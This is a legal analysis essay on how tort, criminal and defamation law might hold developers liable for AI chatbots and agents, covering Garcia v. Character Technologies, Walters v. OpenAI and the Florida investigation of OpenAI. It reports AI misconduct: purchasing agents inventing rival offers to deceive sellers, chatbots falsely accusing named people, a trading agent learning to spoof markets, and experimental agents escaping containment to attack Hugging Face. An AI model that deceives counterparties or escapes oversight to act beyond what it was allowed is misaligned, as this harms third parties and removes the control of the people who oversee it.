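Without this limit, a developer's intention would depend on how much people use its product. A chatbot that makes a false accusation in one answer out of ten million also produces 500 victims if it gives five billion answers. Its developer would intend as many accusations as the first chatbot's developer, even though its chatbot is a hundred times more accurate. A far less accurate chatbot that falsely accuses someone in one answer out of 1,000, but gives only 200 answers, has about an 18 per cent chance of accusing anybody, so its developer would not intend any accusations.

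The limit stops protecting the developer once the developer can identify the victim. Suppose a professor complains that the chatbot calls her a thief in 30 per cent of its answers about her, and the developer's records show that 200 people ask about her each month. If the developer confirms the problem and does nothing, it can expect about 60 more false accusations every month, so harm to her is practically certain. Disputes about named people have begun to reach the courts. In July 2026, Google was ordered to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

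Sellers are in the same position as the 500. If a developer's model handles 100,000 negotiations a year and invents an offer in one of every 100, it will deceive about 1,000 sellers. The developer can't say which ones, so it doesn't intend to deceive any particular seller. The same figures are still excellent evidence that the developer was careless, or reckless if it had seen them.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

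In the best-known American case on a chatbot developer's own fault, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become addicted to one of the company's companion chatbots, and that the app was defective and had caused his death. She also sued the company's founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

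Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability and wrongful death. On negligence, she reasoned that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, so she did not dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

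The judge dismissed the claims against Alphabet and the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she found the conduct insufficiently outrageous and aimed at the son, not the mother. But the claims about careless design survived, and no one had to decide what the chatbot intended.

The product liability ruling was narrower than people sometimes suggest. According to the order, as quoted by Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the app was a product only where a claim concerned defects in the app itself, not the "ideas or expressions" it contained. A lack of age checks would count as a defect. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it says. The distinction is especially hard to draw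 when an agent lies. The seller's complaint is about a sentence, but the seller would have to present the problem as a missing check on what the agent can claim.

Conway also accepted that Google might have had actual knowledge of the defect, based on the allegation that its employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text. It is generous to infer from a general worry about language models that Google knew another company was distributing a defective app. As Goldman points out, the judge could not yet consider whether anyone had dealt with the problem in the meantime. The inference was enough to let the claim proceed, but a jury should require much more evidence.

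The case never reached a jury. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and on 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again (Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*). Gervais and Nay rightly warn readers not to make too much of the case, but some of their own footnotes present Garcia's allegations as the court's findings, when the court found no facts about the chatbot or its design.

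Later rulings have not filled the gap. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a related wrongful death suit in favour of the state proceedings, a procedural decision that did not address defects (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Eight state attorneys general announced new suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). By 25 October, Moen could find no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December, according to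 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia's case ended. Even a plaintiff who proves a developer's fault may have trouble collecting damages.

### The parrot and the fraud bot

*Garcia* involved a death, and negligence law has always protected people against physical harm. If a chatbot subjects a child to sexualised conversations that cause severe distress but no physical injury, the child may have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. A person who loses money because an agent lied may have no negligence claim either. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem".

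The rule about money comes from cases such as *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants carelessly audited a company's books, a lender relied on the audit, and the company failed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, because otherwise one mistake could expose them to claims from anyone who happened to read the audit. He allowed a fraud claim to go to trial, since accountants who vouch for figures they don't genuinely believe may be dishonest. Unlike the accountants, who signed the audit themselves, the developer of a purchasing agent doesn't sign the agent's emails.

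Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who lets his pet parrot escape. The parrot starts saying clever-sounding things about the market, and somebody buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that carelessly releases a fraudulent agent is obviously in a different position, but existing negligence law treats the two alike.

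Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did it. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would be far too broad, because developers who retire an old model might have to compensate users who grieve for it. He also thinks a duty not to enable fraud by others would be too broad, because it could cover a programmer who teaches a young person to code if the student later becomes a fraudster.

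The comparison with a human therefore determines only which losses a human organisation must try to prevent. It does not make the agent a wrongdoer, and a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its agent lies. The Rhode Island bills would have taken the as-if-human test much further, making developers liable however careful they had been.

Ramakrishnan offers several grounds for the new duty. He argues that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, so they should not be able to deny responsibility for it. This is the weakest ground, as he partly concedes, because a victim will rarely have relied on such a promise. He also argues that most people already think developers have a moral duty of this kind, and that courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on someone else's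 care. Finally, he argues that a developer makes the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires a person.

He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer usually has no such warning about a particular negotiation, but it can test its model in thousands of mock negotiations before release, which a bank cannot do with an employee.

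Ramakrishnan sometimes describes the relevant behaviour as conduct that would be fraudulent in a human "with the requisite mental state", but leaves unclear whether a court should assume that mental state or require evidence of it. If a court assumes it, every false statement that an agent makes in business could count, including an honest misreading of an old document. That would bring back the broad duty he rejects. It makes more sense to require evidence that the agent had the functional equivalent of knowledge and purpose, and Ramakrishnan accepts that an agent can have intentions in this sense.

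### Is a lie evidence of carelessness?

A victim who establishes the duty must still prove that the developer breached it. This can be expensive, and many of the experts who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them or still own shares in those companies. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a plaintiff take the case to a jury by proving only that the model malfunctioned, for example that it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but wouldn't have to. He also mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

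The idea resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from carelessness. Whether a lie is that kind of accident depends on how much difference care makes. Suppose careful developers' agents lie in one negotiation out of 1,000 and careless developers' agents in ten. If the two groups' agents handle equal numbers of negotiations, about 91 per cent of lies come from careless developers' agents. If careful developers' agents handle 90 per cent of the negotiations, the figure falls to about 53 per cent. If they still handle 90 per cent but carelessness only triples the rate of lying, it falls to 25 per cent, so a lie would more likely come from a careful developer's agent.

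Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for negotiating agents. The weaker version of the rule is a reasonable response, since the developer can produce its test results and the jury can compare them with the lie. The stronger version would make some careful developers pay because their records were incomplete, and would be hard to distinguish from strict liability.

### The seller against the developer

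Under existing law, the seller should lose. Nobody at the developer knew about the message, so the developer did not commit fraud. It had no dealings with the seller that could create a duty to protect the seller from financial loss, and product liability is unlikely to cover an undeserved discount.

If a court accepted Ramakrishnan's duty, the developer's liability would depend on its testing. Suppose it marketed the model for purchasing, knew from published research that such agents bluff, and never ran a mock negotiation. Testing and retraining would have cost $500,000 and prevented half of the 1,000 lies its model tells each year. At $15,000 per lie, that would have saved sellers $7.5 million a year. A court should count the sellers' losses in full, even if the developer objects that the buyers gained the same amount, because the buyers had no right to money they obtained by deception.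 On these facts the developer was negligent, and it should compensate the seller for whatever the buying company hasn't paid.

A developer would not be liable if it had run the tests, reduced the rate of lying to one in 2,000 negotiations, and told its customers to check any claim about a competitor. Punitive damages would be appropriate only for worse conduct, such as managers reading an internal report on the lies and releasing the model without trying to fix the problem.

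The agent's log still matters because it helps determine whether the developer owed the seller a duty of care. If the log shows that the agent searched for a competitor, found none and made one up, the developer owed that duty, because a human who did the same would have committed deceit. If the agent misread an old quotation, there was no deceit and the developer owed no duty, even if its testing was just as careless and the seller lost the same $15,000. This is hard on the seller in the second case, but the alternative is to make developers liable in negligence for every wrong number an agent sends to anyone.

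## Crimes and defamation that require a real state of mind

The seller seeks only money. Suppose a prosecutor instead brings a criminal fraud charge against the manager who set up the purchasing agent, though he never saw the message about the $80,000 offer. A court might ascribe a knowing lie to the agent to make the company pay $15,000. But if the same ascribed lie could send the manager to prison, the state would be punishing him for something he knew nothing about. English murder law allowed something similar for a few years.

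### The constable on the car

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), Jim Smith was driving in London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car when a police constable told him to pull over. Smith accelerated, and the constable clung to the zigzagging car until he fell in front of another vehicle and died. Smith said he had panicked and had not meant to hurt anyone. A jury convicted him of capital murder, the Court of Criminal Appeal reduced this to manslaughter, and the House of Lords restored the murder conviction.

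The Lords held that what Smith had actually contemplated did not matter. Once the jury found that he was deliberately doing something unlawful to someone, it only had to ask whether an ordinary, responsible person would have foreseen serious injury as the natural and probable result. This test came close to Holmes's rule for the workman who throws a beam into a busy street. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would apply much the same test to software.

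Many lawyers attacked the decision, and in 1963 the High Court of Australia refused to follow it. Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, which says a court or jury is not "bound in law to infer" that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. The court or jury must decide from all the evidence what he did intend or foresee. A jury can still conclude that a driver who swerves with a constable hanging off his car means to injure him badly. But if it thinks the driver stupidly believed the constable could step off safely, it must acquit the driver of murder.

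Section 8 is about people accused of crimes, so it would not stop an English court from presuming an AI agent's intention in a claim for compensation. Parliament removed the injustice of imprisoning people for what they failed to foresee, and that injustice does not arise for the agent because nobody can imprison it. It does arise if a prosecutor uses the agent's presumed intention against a human being.

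### What the American cases forbid

Theft had always required criminal intent, and in *Morissette v. United States*, the case of the man who sold the Air Force's bomb casings, the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had abolished this requirement just because the statute didn't state it. The Court also objected to the trial judge's presumption of intent because no testimony could overcome it, which in effect removed intent from the crime. An ordinary theft statute therefore doesn't cover a person whose software took something without his knowledge, unless the legislature clearly says so.

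The Court accepted that some regulatory offences, such as those about food and drugs, can be committed without intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined $250. Legislators could write a similar offence for people who run AI agents, but a prison sentence would be much harder to defend than a small fine.

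In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing it "purposely or knowingly", as the charge required. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because jurors could have thought that they had to find intent, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the state must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Court rejected a similar instruction even though the judge had said that the defendant could rebut the presumption. Judges may still tell jurors that they can infer intent from conduct.

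Two later cases concern threats. Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife, among others. A jury convicted him after the judge said it was enough that a reasonable person would have expected readers to see a threat. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the federal statute required more than negligence, but did not decide whether recklessness was enough. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that the Constitution requires the state, before punishing someone for a threat, to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence.

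None of these defendants used an AI agent, and none of the rulings forbids a court to presume something about software. A presumption about the agent's intention proves nothing against the manager, because the crime requires that he himself meant to deceive the seller. Against the company, a prosecutor might argue that the agent's intention counts as the company's, as an employee's would. The agent's intention would then be an element of the crime, and *Sandstrom* should bar the judge from ordering the jury to presume it. *Francis* should bar even a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Rhode Island bills, though that presumption raises no such problem in a civil case.

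A legislature could try to avoid this problem by defining a crime that doesn't depend on the agent's intention, such as operating an agent that sends messages a reasonable person would find threatening. The prosecution would then prove every element, which is all *Sandstrom* requires. But under *Counterman*, if the messages count as the company's speech, someone at the company would presumably have to have been reckless about them. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's speech.

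### Decoys that lasted milliseconds

Software sometimes shows the purpose of the person who commissioned it. In 2011, the commodities trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed a small order to buy copper futures, for example, and then several large orders to sell. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. The small order went through at the lower price, and the program cancelled the large ones. It then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. All this took less than a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

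American law forbids "spoofing", which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, so the case depended on what Coscia intended when he placed his. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The program cancelled them after a set fraction of a second, or when the small order went through, or when anyone began to accept one of the large ones, although an honest trader hopes that somebody will accept an order. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders went through, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. A jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

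The court didn't need to ascribe an intention to the program, because the design was evidence of Coscia's own. That evidence is missing when a trading system independently develops a strategy of deception or market manipulation, as Gervais and Nay imagine. Suppose a trader tells an agent only to maximise profit, and it learns to place large orders and withdraw them. The exchange's records might show the same 0.08 per cent, but no programmer could testify about decoys, and the trader could truthfully say that he hadn't known. If he then read the records and left the agent running, a jury could infer that he now wanted it to spoof.

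The person who writes the software can be harder to convict than the person who uses it. Jitesh Thakkar's firm built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, who admitted spoofing, and prosecutors charged Thakkar too. In 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The program was useful to a spoofer, but prosecutors could not convince the jury that Thakkar shared Sarao's purpose.

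### Deleting the defendant

If no human had the required state of mind, a court could in theory convict the program. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argued for this in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He treats knowledge as receiving factual data and understanding it, and thinks that software with cameras or other sensors can do both. He also thinks software can have intention, because it can have a goal and act to achieve it. Most crimes don't require feelings such as hatred, so he doesn't think a program's lack of them prevents conviction. In his scheme, deletion replaces the death penalty, a period out of use replaces prison, and a program with no money can work off a fine.

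The penalties are the weakest part of the proposal. An operator can delete a dangerous program without a trial, and deleting it achieves little if a copy is running somewhere else. Gervais and Nay similarly write that agents can "shape shift into other instantiations". Their more basic objection is that punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. They want to rely mainly on civil liability and regulation and keep criminal law as a backstop.

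Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take a more qualified view in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus mainly on harms that look criminal but that nobody can trace to a culpable human. Convicting the AI system might show victims that society condemns what happened, and the threat of losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. Abbott and Sarch don't think that lacking a human mind rules out conviction. The law already convicts corporations, and a program's behaviour could show too little regard for other people's interests even if the program felt nothing. But they conclude that the benefits of punishing AI don't justify the radical legal changes it would require. Modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits.

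The conclusion seems right. Even the argument about careful owners only weakly supports the opposing view, because a court can fine the owners directly. Convicting the software would add only condemnation, and it is hard to know whether victims would value that.

### Punishing the release

Gervais and Nay would rather punish people for creating the danger. Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Suppose a hospital manager knows that a prescribing agent regularly confuses milligrams with micrograms and connects it to the pharmacy anyway. He could be guilty before any patient receives a wrong dose, and the prosecutor would not have to address the agent's intent.

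Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures define similar endangerment offences for deploying inadequately controlled AI. They warn that broad offences could discourage innovation, but they don't draft a narrow one, which is most of the difficulty. An offence that required only awareness of some risk would cover every developer, because every developer knows that its model might do something terrible. Nor could a developer easily tell from the word "unjustifiable" which risks are prohibited. A narrower offence might apply to someone who releases a model for a listed use, such as prescribing, after a test has revealed a specific danger, without taking a precaution that he knew would reduce it. The existing offence would not apply to the purchasing agent's case, because its lies put nobody in physical danger.

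Prosecutors can also charge the wrong person with such offences. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. Mukherjee and Chang cite that decision when they warn that the nearest human may be blamed, however little control that person had. Prosecutors did charge the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She may well have deserved it, but an offence aimed at reckless release would need to cover the people who decide that a system is ready.

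### "If ChatGPT were a person"

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility.

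Uthmeier's remark is an as-if-human test, but no Florida statute gives that test legal effect against OpenAI. The remark may also be wrong about a human in the chatbot's place. The accused man asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to get media attention, according to Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. A person answering these questions might have guessed what he was planning. But an article in Just Security explains that aiding a crime usually requires a specific intent, and guessing that someone is planning a crime is not the same as intending to help him. To convict the company, prosecutors would also normally need to show that an employee had a guilty state of mind, which would be hard if nobody at OpenAI read the conversations before the shooting.

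Uthmeier's office appears to be looking for such people. It subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. In September, Uthmeier asked "What intentionality was there?" and how much executives had known. Internal documents might show that managers knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and did nothing. That could be reckless, but it would fall well short of intending to help with a murder.

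Uthmeier also proposed a law to punish companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that participates in a crime. They would face heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and a suspension of their activity in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. But The Capitolist (2026) noted that his office had not specified what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove none, a company could be guilty of a crime because one user had tricked a well-designed chatbot. Florida's legislators won't consider a bill before March 2027 unless there is a special session. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) described a civil suit that Uthmeier had filed on 1 June and a probe into possible criminal charges.

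### The break-in at Hugging Face

A chatbot that answers a gunman's questions is at most an accomplice. In July 2026, however, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out the forbidden act themselves when they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to a civil complaint against OpenAI by the California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

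The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) discusses the Act's recklessness offence, but that offence still requires intentional access and allows recklessness only about the damage. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), mentions wilful blindness, which would require somebody at OpenAI to have thought a break-in highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. No court had ruled on hacking by an autonomous agent when the two firms wrote. By 13 October nobody had filed criminal charges over the attack, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

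People disagree about whether the test was reckless. The legal news site Above the Law compares it to a crash test. Developers routinely remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents contained. California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A criminal court would have to decide whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, because ignoring a warning one has noticed may be reckless, while missing it is at most careless. California can leave that question open because its claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not hacking.

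In September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a riskier civil suit under California's computer crime law. It must prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused access to them, without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit also invokes AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI system's autonomy. But the nonprofit must still prove knowledge. OpenAI knew that it was running the agents. The nonprofit must persuade the court either that this is enough or that somebody at OpenAI knew the agents were accessing Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

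Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the Act to "AI agent operators". A June executive order already directs prosecutors to prioritize anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", according to Above the Law. That wording fits someone like Coscia, who used software for his own unlawful purpose, better than a company that loses control of a test.

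### What a newspaper has to know

Defamation is usually a civil matter, but like a crime, it can require a real state of mind. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained several small errors. The Supreme Court held that a public official can't recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Recklessness here is subjective, so the defendant must in fact have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. A private person can often win by proving negligence, but may need to prove actual malice to get punitive damages.

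*Sullivan* also addressed whose state of mind counts. Articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked them. The Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because the state of mind had to be "brought home to" the people at the newspaper responsible for publishing the advertisement. This is in tension with O'Keefe and his co-authors' suggestion that an AI agent might know whatever was common in its training data. If a newspaper doesn't know everything in its own files, it is hard to see how a developer could know everything in its model's training data.

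### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false accusation came from a Georgia trial court in May 2025, in a suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but later produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl found that the accusation was false within about an hour and a half and did not publish it.

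The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and ChatGPT's message about the link. Walters had not shown negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. He was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the summary was false or had serious doubts about it. He had suffered no actual loss and was not entitled to presumed or punitive damages.

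Walters had argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes makes things up. The judge held that knowing a mistake is possible is very different from being aware that a statement is probably false. That must be right, since every newspaper editor knows the paper will print some errors this year. Her ruling about the reasonable reader is much narrower than it sounds, because Riehl could compare the summary with the real complaint. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have nothing to compare the answer with, and she can't learn from a general warning about errors that this particular answer is wrong. The ruling does not bind other courts.

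### When nobody saw the sentence

Some later plaintiffs have tried to supply the missing knowledge by complaining to the company before they sue. Robby Starbuck, the activist whose suit against Google survived an early challenge in July 2026, had previously sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said he had told Meta months before he sued, and they settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over AI summaries that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company may be able to recover its losses by proving negligence, without showing that anyone at Google knew the summaries were false.

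A complaint matters because it concerns a particular accusation. Suppose that the professor whom a chatbot calls a thief in 30 per cent of its answers about her is a public figure. Before she complains, nobody at the company has any belief about the accusation. An employee who then investigates learns that it is false every time it appears. If the people in charge know this and leave the chatbot unchanged, they are publishing a sentence they know to be false, even though they don't see each copy. A manager who refuses to investigate because he would rather not know is hardly safer, since the Supreme Court has treated purposeful avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

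But the complaint has to reach a human. If software answers the professor's email and files it, nobody with control over the chatbot knows about the accusation. A court could call this purposeful avoidance if managers set up the system to stay ignorant, but probably not if they set it up to save money.

A plaintiff might argue that the chatbot's own state of mind should count. *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a privacy case, gives some support. A reporter invented parts of a story about a family, and his newspaper was held liable for his knowing falsehoods without proof that its editors knew about them. Suppose a chatbot writes in its reasoning that it has found no record of any crime, and then tells the user about three convictions. The plaintiff would say that the company is liable for the chatbot's falsehoods just as the newspaper was for the reporter's. Ayres and Balkin's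 argument that AI has no liberty to protect would support holding the company liable.

In *Cantrell*, however, a person knew the story was false. If software takes his place, the company pays for a statement that no person knew to be false or doubted, which *Sullivan* is supposed to prevent when the plaintiff is a public figure. Unless the Supreme Court relaxes the rule for AI, such a plaintiff should have to find a person who knew the statement was false or doubted it. A legislature could make that person easier to find by requiring companies to have an employee read and investigate every complaint of this kind.
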